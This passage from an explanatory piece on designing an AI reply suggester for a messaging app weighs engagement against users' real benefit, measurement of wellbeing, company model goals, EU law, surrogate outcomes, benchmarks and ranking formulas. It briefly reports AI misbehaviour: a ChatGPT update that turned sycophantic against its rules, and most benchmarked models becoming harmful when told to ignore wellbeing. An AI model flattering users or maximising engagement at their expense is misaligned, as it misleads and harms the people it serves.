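| Original | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds the user's real interest for longer | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Much more moreish | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5 | 1 |

The company sees only the number of items consumed. The second and third versions raise that number by the same amount, but one leaves the user better off and the other leaves the user worse off. If the company keeps increasing p, consumption reaches 6 items at p = 0.8, where the net benefit is zero. If p rises any further, the user quits, right after consumption has reached its highest level.

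Impulse is one reason people can engage more without benefiting more. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this can also happen when the most engaging content holds people's interest for longer but gives them less value per item. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

The split between the two selves applies to suggested replies too, though the formulas don't carry over directly because tapping a reply isn't much like scrolling through a feed. A user in a queue taps "No problem!" and an hour later wishes they had asked about the bad day. If the acceptance rate rises, the suggestions may have moved closer to what people want to say, or they may have become easier to tap without thinking. If the system were instead rewarded for the number of messages exchanged, it could start ending every suggestion with a question, because suggestions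 that do, like B and C, tend to get an answer.

Users' behaviour is sometimes a good guide to what benefits them. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement gives users close to the greatest possible benefit if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything on offer is about equally valuable. Replies about logistics, such as "Yes, 3pm works", probably come close to meeting these conditions, so the acceptance rate may be an adequate measure for them. To find out which case applies, a company can ask a sample of users how satisfied they are and check whether satisfaction rises or falls as engagement rises.

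In the model, people's real preferences are the ones they have on reflection. Few people would dispute this about eating potato chips, but in a friendship the first impulse may be the better guide. For example, someone might start typing "oh no, what happened??", think about it, and send "No problem!" instead.

### The case against wellbeing goals

A team that tunes its product for friendship or wellbeing is making small decisions about how other people should live, inside their private messages. This is usually called paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. OpenAI has a similar worry about its models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the thinking behind the company's public rules for model behaviour, says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If OpenAI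 trained them to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

But no suggester is neutral. Offering A because most people tap it also favours one way of answering a friend's bad day, even if nobody wrote that down as a goal. The objection is therefore strongest against goals that users can't see or change, and the app could address it by letting them choose between "keep it short", "be warm" and "just remind me". A setting chosen at leisure is also probably closer to someone's considered preference than a tap made in a hurry. However, many people never open the settings, so the team still has to choose the default goal that will apply to them.

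Cultural bias is harder to fix with a setting. Asking "What happened?" shows ordinary concern in some friendships and is prying in others, so a single model of warmth would push everyone toward one group's manners. Indian participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study drifted toward Western writing styles even though the tool they used had no social goal. A tool that scores replies for warmth could make this worse by giving other manners lower scores. User-set goals help people who know what they want to change. For other users, the team has to check whether different groups, including the people who receive the messages, share its idea of a good reply.

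Suggestions can also steer users covertly. Users are owed disclosure of the goal behind the suggestions, because they can't object to a goal they don't know about. But disclosure may not protect them, since warnings made no difference in the experiments with slanted autocomplete. An opt-out protects users better if turning the suggestions off is as easy as leaving them on, though it doesn't protect the recipient.

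The objection that should worry a team most is that a company that earns more when people use its app more has a reason to believe that using the app is good for them. Wellbeing plausibly includes connection with other people, but if the team measures connection by the number of messages sent, it is maximising engagement again.

Treating wellbeing as a limit instead of a target partly answers all of these objections. The team pursues a more modest goal, such as replies that users would stand by, and rejects any change that leaves people worse off. In testing, wellbeing becomes a guardrail metric, a measure that must not get worse while the team improves another. People can often agree on what makes a life worse even when they disagree about what makes it good. The team also no longer counts extra use as success in itself.

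A limit on harm gives nobody a reason to build a feature that would help a lonely user, and almost any feature will pass a small, short test for harm. The limit also can't be the only objective because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, an app could eliminate all the use that people regret by driving everyone away.

### The friend who never chose the tool

All of these replies give choices to the user. The friend who cancelled dinner never chose the suggester, can't change its settings and may not know that it exists. In *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, Battisti (2025) argues that people in this position can have a claim on the sender. Battisti starts with an imagined couple, Jamie and Kia, who are arguing by text. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reviews its answers and sends them. The answers express what Jamie means better than Jamie could have,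 and the couple make up. Many people would still feel that Jamie has done something wrong.

Battisti considers three explanations and finds each incomplete. The first is that Jamie hid the use of ChatGPT, but Kia could reasonably be unhappy even if Jamie had been open about it. The second is that Jamie made too little effort, but some people apologise well with hardly any effort and nobody blames them. The third is that Jamie doesn't care enough about the relationship, but someone insecure about their writing might use ChatGPT precisely because they do care.

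Battisti's own explanation is that partners must perform some duties themselves. Someone who has agreed to mow the lawn can fulfil that duty by paying a gardener, but someone whose partner's sister has died can't pay a psychologist to do the consoling, even if the psychologist is better at it. Apologizing is like consoling in this respect. To fulfil such a duty, a person has to do the thinking and feeling behind the words, and the words have to fit the person their partner knows. Even if ChatGPT learned to imitate Jamie perfectly, Jamie wouldn't have done that thinking and feeling.

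This means that a team tuning the reply suggester for relationship quality would have the app write the part of the message that the friend has most reason to want from the user. In B, "No problem" settles the dinner, which an app can do as well as anyone, but "Sorry about your day" is consolation. Battisti has no objection to an AI that asks questions and helps people understand their own feelings before they talk to their partner, and treats grammar checks and translation as much less serious than drafting. The hint about the rough day looks fine by this standard, but B looks doubtful.

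One objection is that people already ask friends how to word difficult messages. Battisti accepts that a friend who supplies the words raises the same problem, which many people will find too strict. Greetings cards are another awkward case, since their printed verses don't usually make anyone feel cheated, though the recipient can see that it's a card. Battisti allows that these duties depend on what the two people can reasonably expect of each other, so two friends who knowingly send each other suggested replies all day may have little to complain about. A rough day is also less serious than a bereavement, and the argument is mainly about romantic partners and heavy use of AI.

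The friend also has a simpler claim not to be deceived or harmed. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish between the people whose instructions Claude should act on and third parties, whose interests it should still take into account. That division seems sensible for the messaging app. The user decides what to say, and the recipient's interests limit what the app may offer. Giving recipients an equal say over the wording would go too far, because senders should be free to write some unwelcome messages, such as one that ends a relationship.

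### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published goals for their general assistants, which people also use to draft messages. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) defines the goal as people leaving "having done what you came for", rather than time spent or clicks. It describes spending less time in the product as often a sign of success, and announces reminders to take a break during long sessions. For a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to ask questions and weigh the pros and cons without giving an answer.

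In the same post, OpenAI said that it also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful, and that it expects people to subscribe if ChatGPT helps them. Return visits are better evidence of usefulness than time spent. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit means that the user expects some benefit. But it doesn't show how much, and the user in the last row of the table above keeps coming back for a quarter of the original benefit. The model also leaves out people who open an app from habit.

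OpenAI has since put more of this in writing. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it added a section called "No other objectives" to the Model Spec in September 2025, which it describes as a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" weakens this commitment, because OpenAI presumably decides which time is beneficial. In October 2025 it added "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Neither users nor developers can override this section, unlike the defaults that make up much of the Spec, so it is in effect a wellbeing limit of the kind described earlier.

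Anthropic puts wellbeing closer to the centre. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is. They rule out sycophancy and encouraging engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. They draw on all three accounts of wellbeing. People should leave feeling better off, any reliance should be the kind they would endorse on reflection, and honesty, genuine connection and personal growth count as signs of real care. To avoid imposing a single idea of the good life, they appeal to humanity's accumulated wisdom, under which both flattery and moralising count as failures. That is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the model's judgement, and traditions differ on where concern ends and moralising begins.

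Both companies also have commercial reasons for their choices. Askell and Carlsmith call Claude central to Anthropic's commercial success, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of its three main goals. Models also may not follow their company's published goals. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of a ChatGPT update that made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's rules.

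### What European law rules out

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some forms of manipulation whatever goal a company sets. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. This must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The article also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way.

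The harm can fall on someone other than the person whose behaviour changes, so a recipient's losses can count, but the threshold is high. The ban almost certainly allows a visible suggestion to say "Talk later?". A suggester with a hidden political slant would be a closer case, but a regulator would have to show a distorted decision and significant harm, and the autocomplete experiments measured only a shift in opinion. A team that only obeys the ban could still do most of what this section warns against.

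### Writing the goal down

A written statement makes it harder for a team to redefine success once the results come in. The one-page example below is filled in with possible answers for the reply suggester.

1. Say which messages the goal covers. Here, it covers one-to-one chats with friends. Work chats and group chats need their own statements.
2. Write the goal as one sentence about people, without any product measures in it: "Help people answer their friends in words they would still stand by the next day." This is a considered-preference goal. The team chose it over relationship quality because some users want more distance from the person they are writing to.
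3. Name everyone the tool affects and say what standing they have. The writer decides what to send. The recipient's interests limit what the app may offer. People who turn the tool off should be no worse off for it.
4. Rank the goals that could conflict, for example agency first, then relationship quality, then speed. With this ranking, the team would reject a feature that improved friendships by making curt replies hard to send.
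5. List the limits that no gain elsewhere can justify crossing. The app doesn't invent feelings or facts. It offers hints for apologies and condolences but never finished wording. It doesn't choose suggestions to change anyone's opinions, and it doesn't propose warm replies to people the user has muted.
6. Choose the default and the user's controls. Short replies and hints are on from the start, and warmer drafts are available to those who ask for them. The settings page states the goal in plain words and has an off switch.
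7. Name the proxy and the most likely way it could mislead. The team might use the share of sent suggestions that users say, a day later, they would send again. People may defend a message simply because they have already sent it.
8. Decide in advance which results would count against a change. If the acceptance rate rises while the next-day share falls, the change doesn't launch. If people use the suggester less and stand by more of what they send, the team counts that as a success, and its managers have to agree to this before the test starts.
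9. Give one named person the authority to stop a launch, and set a date for reviewing the statement. Anyone who wants to change the goal has to record the reason before seeing the next set of results.

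## Measuring the chosen goal

The team's written goal is to help people answer their friends in words they would still stand by the next day, but the app only records taps, edits and times. To turn the goal into a number, the team has to name the outcome, choose who reports it and when, pick an instrument (the question, scale or count that produces the number), and check that the instrument tracks the outcome.

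### From a sentence to a number

"Better conversations" is too vague to use as an outcome, because a team could claim it whether chats got warmer, shorter or longer. "A day later, the writer would send the same message again" is much more specific. It doesn't cover how the recipient felt, so a team that also cares about that needs a second outcome with its own measure.

A change can affect one outcome without detectably affecting closely related ones. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, but the researchers found no significant effect on mood or on broader psychological wellbeing. If they had measured only mood, they would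 have missed the effect on loneliness.

The messaging app has to ask the writer whether they would send a message again and the friend whether it felt caring. Asking the friend is awkward because a question like "How did this suggested reply make you feel?" reveals that an app helped, and Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that this knowledge alone could lower the rating. Hohenstein and colleagues had a milder version of this problem because they shuffled the order of their questionnaires, so some participants had to guess how often their partner had used smart replies before rating the partner's friendliness. The app could instead recruit pairs of friends who know that it offers suggestions and ask them about whole chats without pointing to any particular message.

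The timing of the question also affects the answers. People asked right after they tap a suggestion are still in the hurry that made them tap it. By the next day, the friend has probably replied and the writer has had time to regret the message, though some writers will have forgotten it. Other effects take longer to appear. When the two-week break in Zhao and colleagues' experiment ended, the groups didn't differ significantly in how competent or autonomous people felt. Two weeks later, the group that had taken the long break scored higher on both, by about 0.18 standard deviations. This could be a real delayed effect, but only 442 of the 625 participants answered the later survey, so the difference may partly reflect who responded.

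### Choosing an instrument

It's usually better to borrow a validated questionnaire, one that researchers have already tested for consistency and for agreement with other evidence, than to write a new one. A common choice for mood, which psychologists call affect, is the PANAS, a list of 20 feelings by Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988). The Satisfaction with Life Scale, by Diener, Emmons and colleagues (1985), consists of five statements. Many surveys measure loneliness with a three-question version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Ownership of text, the feeling that the words are one's own, has no equally standard scale, so researchers tend to adapt statements from other fields.

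The table lists these alongside partner ratings, behaviour, and language models used as judges. Items marked with an asterisk are invented examples.

| Measure | Who or what supplies it | Sample item | Scale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood (PANAS) | Writer or friend | "Enthusiastic" | 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely) | Leaves out quiet feelings such as calm, which a kind message may well produce |
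| Life satisfaction | Writer or friend | "I am satisfied with my life" | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | Probably too stable to register a change in one app |
| Loneliness | Writer or friend | "How often do you feel left out?" | 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often) | Coarse, and some people don't like to admit to it |
| Perceived cooperation | Conversation partner | "We worked well together"* | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), seven statements | Suits a shared task better than a chat between friends |
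| Partner's warmth | Conversation partner | How accurately "friendly" describes the partner | 1 (extremely inaccurate) to 7 (extremely accurate) | An old friend's opinion may hardly move after one chat |
| Ownership of text | Writer | "This message feels like mine"* | 1 to 7 | People can feel that they own words which a system steered |
| Continued contact | App logs | Did the two exchange messages the following month?* | Yes or no, or a count | Misses calls and meetings, and includes quarrels |
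| Quality of the reply | Language model | "Does this reply acknowledge the friend's bad day?"* | Yes or no | The model sees the text but doesn't know the friendship |

The warmth rating is a good example of how much design can go into one number. Hohenstein and colleagues asked people how accurately each of 16 adjectives described their partner, averaged the ratings in pairs, and combined six of the eight pairs:

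affiliation = (gentle, tender) − (unsympathetic, warmthless) + 0.707 × [(friendly, outgoing) + (uncunning, unsly) − (sly, cunning) − (unsociable, antisocial)]

The underlying theory arranges personality traits in a circle, with warmth as one axis and dominance as the other. Gentleness lies on the warmth axis, so it has a weight of 1 when measuring warmth. Friendliness lies halfway between the two axes, at 45 degrees, so its weight is the cosine of 45 degrees, about 0.707.

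Each warm pair in the formula is offset by a cold pair of equal weight. Someone who answers 7 to everything therefore scores 7 − 7 + 0.707 × (7 + 7 − 7 − 7) = 0, the same as someone who answers 1 to everything. Response bias is any tendency to answer in a way that doesn't depend on what the question is about, and this scoring removes one kind of it. On a questionnaire made only of flattering statements, enthusiastic people will score high on everything.

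People may also give the answer they think researchers want, or the one that makes them look consistent. Two weeks after the break in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people from the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group did (0.43 standard deviations less). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the recorded time didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the difference was only about a quarter as large as the reported one. The reports may still have been partly right, because the recorded difference was in the same direction and the records covered only one assistant. Designers of a messaging app should expect some flattering answers if they ask users, "Are you using suggestions more thoughtfully now?"

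Language models are the cheapest of these sources and can grade every suggestion before anyone sees it, but they have response biases too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-4, then the strongest model available, to choose the better of two answers in both orders. It gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. They also found that some judges favoured long answers. Newer models are probably less biased, but running each comparison in both orders costs little. Swapping the order doesn't supply missing context, though. A judge could reasonably prefer "What happened?" to "No problem!" as a reply to a friend who had a bad day at work, and be wrong because that friend hates talking about work.

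### Checking the number

An instrument is reliable if it gives much the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers express reliability as a share from 0 to 1, namely how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences and how much from noise. Low reliability hides relationships that exist:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

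Suppose that standing by one's messages has a true correlation of 0.5 with feeling close to one's friends. If a one-tap question about standing by messages has a reliability of 0.4 and a closeness questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, the team will see a correlation of about 0.28 and may drop a good question because it looks unrelated to anything. This noise is fixable because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but bias remains however many people answer.

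Validity is whether the number tracks the thing it's supposed to track. Message length is almost perfectly reliable, since counting the same message twice gives the same answer, but it's a poor measure of care. The team could test its next-day question, "Would you send this again?", in several ways before relying on it:

- Answers should be clearly worse for messages that the writer later took back or apologised for. If people stand by nearly everything they have sent, the question can't separate good suggestions from bad ones.
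- Answers should agree with what the same people say in a longer interview about the same messages.
- Answers about suggested replies should move separately from answers about messages the user typed alone. If both rise on Fridays, the question is partly measuring Friday.
- Writers' answers should bear some relation to what their friends report, if the team also hopes to help the friends. A weak relation wouldn't make the question useless, but the team would then have to stop treating it as evidence about both people.

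These checks apply only to the conditions in which the team ran them. A question that measures the goal well when the team is only observing can stop doing so once the system is rewarded for good answers to it.

### Sentiment and time spent

Sentiment scores are convenient because a program can compute them for every message without any effort from the user. VADER, the word-list program in Hohenstein and colleagues' experiments, would probably score "No problem, sorry about your day. Talk later?" below "No problem!" because its list rates "sorry" as slightly negative. A measure like this will tend to give condolences low scores and cheerful messages high ones, even when the cheerfulness hurts the recipient.

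In the 2021 version of their paper, Hohenstein and colleagues repeated the sentiment analysis with a second word-counting program, LIWC, and the main pattern held, so it didn't depend on one word list. But both programs count emotional words, so they can agree and still both score a sympathetic message as negative. They also score the suggested words along with the typed ones, so a system that inserts "Sounds great!" raises the sentiment score without changing how anyone feels.

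Time spent communicating is a poor measure of closeness because people communicate for many reasons. Two friends who live together may text only about shopping, while a couple who are breaking up can exchange a hundred messages in an evening. Zhao and colleagues explored whether changes in people's social lives one week into the break helped explain their loneliness at the end. Time spent socialising accounted for an estimated fall in loneliness of 0.025 standard deviations, and satisfaction with social interactions for 0.054. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is only weak evidence that satisfaction matters more than time. They also found that people's previous daily hours with AI didn't predict how much the break reduced their loneliness, but how long they had had an account did.

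### Anthropic's study of Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, is the largest recent attempt to compare wellbeing with records of AI use. According to Huxiu's Chinese-language account, *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. It measured life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. It also scored how intentional people's AI use was, meaning whether they felt they used it deliberately and could control how much.

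More intentional users tended to score higher on all four measures. The correlation was 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that each measure has in common with intentionality, which is about 13%, 8%, 4% and 3%. Time on Claude.ai, days of activity and number of conversations had almost no relationship with any of the four. Use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had weak positive correlations with some of them, which Anthropic thinks could reflect income.

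This is useful evidence against using minutes to measure either benefit or harm, but much weaker evidence about what a system should increase, because several things could produce the same correlations. Some people rate everything about themselves highly, including their self-control. When Anthropic adjusted for this, the links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, while the other two weakened. People who know what they want may also find it easier to decide when to use AI, so self-knowledge may lead to intentional use. Age could matter too, since the average intentionality score rose from 3.54 out of 5 among people aged 18 to 24 to 4.50 among those aged 65 and over, and older people's lives differ in many ways besides how they use Claude.

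If the messaging team made intentional use its training target anyway, the system might learn to show "Are you sure you want to send this?" before every suggested reply. Users would probably agree more strongly that they had chosen their words deliberately, but their friendships might not change. To justify a target, the team would need evidence that raising it improves people's lives, which means changing it for some people and comparing them with others.

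The near-zero correlations with amount of use don't show that AI has no effect either. If some people gain from heavy use and others lose, the gains and losses can cancel out in the average, as Anthropic acknowledges. Of 578 people interviewed about relationships, 48% said that AI hadn't changed theirs, but 7% had started turning to AI instead of another person, and 5% described friction or distance. Average relationship scores didn't change significantly over the six months. Zhao and colleagues, who took AI away from randomly chosen people, did find an effect on loneliness.

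The survey respondents were also self-selected. They used Claude and were willing to answer questions about it, so the survey missed anyone who had given it up in frustration. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, by contrast, surveyed 20,847 people and found that those who used AI more reported more depressive symptoms, after adjustment for sociodemographic differences. That correlation doesn't show that AI use causes the symptoms, since people who feel low may turn to AI for company or advice. A team could easily choose opposite targets depending on which survey it relied on.

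Dropout is another problem, because only 28% of the March participants appear in the September results. Among those who returned, average capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, the only significant fall among the four measures. The average for the whole original group depends on the other 72%, whom nobody measured again. If their scores rose by just 0.04, the overall change would be zero. If they fell by 0.2, the true decline would be nearly twice the reported one. Dropout can also distort a randomised experiment when it differs between groups. In Zhao and colleagues' follow-up, 76% of the two-week group answered but only 66% of the control group did. In the messaging app, the users most embarrassed by a suggestion may be the first to switch the feature off, and a survey of the remaining users would then make the feature look better than it is.

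Self-reported capability may not be a valid measure of skill. In interviews with 535 people, 15% described a skill that had declined, and 29% had handed one over to AI, yet neither group rated their overall capability significantly lower than other people rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that people may be starting to count what they can do with AI as part of their own capability. If so, a team whose goal is users' writing skill can't rely on asking them how capable they feel, and would have to test how well they write without the suggestions.

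Among those aged 18 to 24, capability fell by 0.27, three times the average fall. Many young people start a new course or job in September, which could make anybody feel less capable, and there was no comparison group of people who don't use Claude.

### Predicting late outcomes from early signals

A friendship can take a year to deepen or fade, and few product teams will wait that long before deciding whether to launch. They can instead use a surrogate measure, an early signal that stands in for a late outcome. The team usually starts by using old data to learn how early signals predict the late outcome. It then runs a short experiment and uses the early signals in each group to predict that group's late outcome.

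In symbols, let T be the treatment (old or new suggestions), S the early signals and Y the late outcome. From old data, the team estimates h(S), the average Y among people with signals S. The predicted effect of the treatment is then:

predicted effect = average h(S) with the new suggestions − average h(S) with the old ones

This works only if the treatment affects Y entirely through S. Put another way, once the team knows S, learning which version a person had must tell it nothing more about Y:

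E[Y | S, T] = E[Y | S]

The relationship between S and Y also has to be the same in the old data as in the new experiment.

Suppose the signal is whether a friend writes back within a day, and the outcome is closeness a year later, on a scale of 0 to 100. In old data, closeness averages 70 when the friend wrote back and 60 when they didn't. New, warmer suggestions raise the share who write back from 50% to 70%. The predicted gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, so the team launches the suggestions. Over the following months, friends realize that the warmth came from the app, and average closeness falls by 3 points both among those who wrote back and among those who didn't. The real effect is a loss of 1 point. The team measured the early signal correctly, but the prediction missed the harm because the harm didn't affect whether friends wrote back within a day.

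The prediction could fail even if nobody found out. Close friends may write back because they are already close. In that case, a system that gets more replies by ending every message with a question would raise S without changing Y.

A much more serious example comes from medicine, where two heart drugs improved a surrogate measure but more than doubled the death rate. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular beats had already responded well to treatment. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

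Surrogates can also work well. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues applied the method to a job training programme in California and found that employment over the first six quarters predicted the programme's effect on employment over nine years. It probably helped that the signals and the outcome were both measures of employment, which are much more alike than a quick reply and a friendship.

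One early signal is unlikely to be enough for the reply suggester. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the effect through social satisfaction (0.054) was only about half the overall effect on loneliness (0.10). The two estimates come from different models, but a prediction based on satisfaction alone would probably have underestimated the overall effect. The team could combine the writer's next-day answer, the friend's rating of the chat and some sign of whether friends have begun to suspect that the writer uses the app. It should also follow a small group of consenting pairs for the full year, because only the outcome at the end can show whether the early signals predicted it.

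### Benchmarks that score models for wellbeing

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing AI models. Several recent benchmarks score models on wellbeing, and a company choosing a model for its suggestion system might be tempted to use their rankings as its measure of wellbeing.

Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* and the news site ForkLog describe HumaneBench, a test from the company Building Humane Technology. It presents models with 800 situations, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals, and scores the answers from −1 to 1 on eight principles, including honesty and respect for the user's attention. Three language models graded the answers, and people scored some by hand to check the grading. The makers tested 15 models with ordinary instructions, with instructions to put people's wellbeing first, and with instructions to ignore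 it. Scores rose by an average of 16% when models were told to put wellbeing first, and about two thirds of the models turned harmful when told to ignore it. Scores therefore depend heavily on how a product instructs the model, so a team would have to test its own set-up.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) describes the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores models on seven dimensions of a good life, namely character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health, financial stability, and faith and spirituality. The test has 1,229 questions, and the first 28 models averaged 60%, according to *Flourishing AI* (2025) by Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and helped to build the benchmark. Language models grade the open-ended answers. The overall score is a geometric mean, the seventh root of the seven scores multiplied together, so one weak area lowers it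 more than it would lower an ordinary average. A model that scored 80 on six dimensions and 20 on faith would have an ordinary average of 71 but a geometric mean of about 66. Someone who thinks an assistant should stay out of religion might consider the low faith score a good sign.

Both benchmarks mainly grade single answers. The maker of HumaneBench wrote in *The measurement problem we can't ignore* that questions about dependence need methods that "track patterns across time". MIT Media Lab's *ImpactBench* partly addresses this with 48,540 longer conversations between ten models and simulated adults and teenagers. Models showed the helpful behaviours in 69% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53%, and human experts reviewed the results. Because the users were simulated, these results describe the models' behaviour but can't show how it affects people, such as whether it makes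 them lonelier.

Nobody seems to have published evidence that people who use a high-scoring model end up better off than people who use a low-scoring one. The scores can still help a team rule out harmful models. Encouraging a teenager to skip meals, for example, is bad on any account of wellbeing, and a team doesn't need a trial to reject a model that does it. The scores are much less informative about whether the higher-scoring of two acceptable models will do more for its users.

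They also grade what an assistant says to its user, not what a user sends to a friend. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests how models respond to people who treat them as companions. Language models wrote its 368 prompts from 31 types of behaviour found in Reddit posts, and an automatic grader labels each response as encouraging companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Follow-up questions that prolong a chat count as encouraging companionship, because they can keep a user talking to a machine. By that standard "What happened?" is a warning sign, though it may be the best of the three suggested replies to a friend who has had a rough day.

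## Building the goal into the system

The team now has a written goal and some ways to measure it. The team can build that goal into the app in six places, which differ in how much work a change takes, how easily the team can undo it, and how easily anyone can see what the change did.

| Where the designer acts | Example in the messaging app | Cost | Undoing it | Seeing its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
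| Prompt | Acknowledge bad news before settling plans | Hours of writing and testing | Takes minutes | Anyone can read the instruction, but only samples of output show how the model applies it |
| Permitted suggestions | No finished wording for condolences | Continuing human review | Quick, one rule at a time | Easy with a fixed list, harder with a filter on free text |
| Ranking | Give weight to a relationship score | Enough data to estimate that score | Quick, since it means changing a number | Easy, since the team can recompute why one reply beat another |
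| Silence | Show nothing under news of a death | Low for a rule, higher for a trained model | Quick | Hard, because nobody reacts to a suggestion that never appeared |
| Form of help | A hint instead of a reply | New interface design | Slow once users have got used to it | Users can see the form, but only experiments show what it does to them |
| Training by reward | Reward replies that lead to good conversations | High, in computing, data and staff time | The team can restore the old model, but can't easily remove one habit from the new one | Hardest, because nobody can read the goal off the model's internal numbers |

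It makes sense to try changes that are easy to make and undo, such as rewording the prompt, before changing the reward used to train the model. A badly chosen reward can lead to unwanted behavior that takes months to notice, while a badly worded prompt might annoy users for an afternoon.

### Prompts and permitted suggestions

A prompt is the written instruction that a language model receives along with the conversation. If the team adds "acknowledge bad news before settling plans" to the prompt, A ("No problem!") will probably stop appearing under the dinner message the same day. Researchers have tested prompts meant to support relationships in studies with people, and the next section covers the results.

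Prompting a model towards a goal can also make it overdo the behaviour. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to ask more clarifying questions while it helped simulated users edit documents. Its interactivity, as rated by a second model, rose from 46 to 62 out of 100, and the drafts moved slightly closer to the target articles. But the model also asked unnecessary questions, and one person who tried it complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". An instruction to be warm could fail in the same way, for example by suggesting "Sorry about your day" in reply to a message about parking.

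A permitted set is much more predictable. Smart Reply produced about 12,900 different suggestions a day, which Kannan and colleagues grouped into 376 intents, so a small team could read nearly everything that users were likely to see. But a fixed list will miss most rare replies, and in a sample of 10 million short replies, more than 40% occurred only once. With a language model, the equivalent is a filter that checks each draft against rules such as "don't invent feelings". Filters make mistakes, so the team has to read samples of both what the filter blocked and what it let through.

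The team can also set rules for the whole set of suggestions, such as reserving one of three buttons for a warmer reply. Google usually put a reply with a different intent in third place, and that position received 20% of all taps on suggestions, compared with 45% for the first and 35% for the second. People would therefore probably use a reserved button sometimes. The team still has to rank A, B and C when showing them together, because the order may affect which one a hurried person taps.

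### Ranking the replies

Suppose the app has room for only one suggestion. For each reply, the team has estimated the chance that the user accepts it and a relationship score from 0 to 1, which predicts how the friend would rate the chat if the user sent that reply. One way to combine them is a weighted sum:

score = acceptance + λ × relationship

Here λ (lambda) sets how much the relationship score counts. The numbers below are invented.

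| Reply | Acceptance | Relationship if sent | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.25 | Score at λ = 0.4 | Acceptance × relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "No problem!" | 0.30 | 0.10 | **0.31** | 0.325 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| B: "No problem, sorry about your day. Talk later?" | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.27 | **0.345** | 0.42 | **0.11** |
| C: "What happened?" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.325 | **0.46** | 0.09 |

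A and B tie when 0.30 + 0.10λ = 0.22 + 0.50λ, which gives λ = 0.2. B and C tie when 0.22 + 0.50λ = 0.10 + 0.90λ, which gives λ = 0.3. So A scores highest when λ is below 0.2, B when it is between 0.2 and 0.3, and C when it is above 0.3.

The weighted sum assumes a fixed exchange rate between the two quantities. At λ = 0.25, the team would give up 2.5 percentage points of acceptance for a gain of 0.1 in the relationship score, however high or low either number already is. The sum also credits a reply for benefits it would bring only if sent. At λ = 0.35, a reply that nobody ever tapped but that would score a perfect 1.0 if sent would get 0.35, more than A's 0.335. Small errors in the estimates can change which reply ranks first. If C's true chance of acceptance were 0.14 instead of 0.10, all three replies would tie at λ = 0.2, and B would not rank first alone at any value of λ.

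Multiplying the two numbers avoids the problem of the reply that nobody taps, since its score would be zero. B wins with 0.11. The product is the average relationship benefit from showing a reply, provided that an ignored suggestion is worth nothing. It has no λ to choose, but it depends on where the relationship scale starts. If the team added 1 to every relationship score, the replies would be no better or worse, yet A and B would tie at 0.33. The same change wouldn't affect the ranking under a weighted sum.

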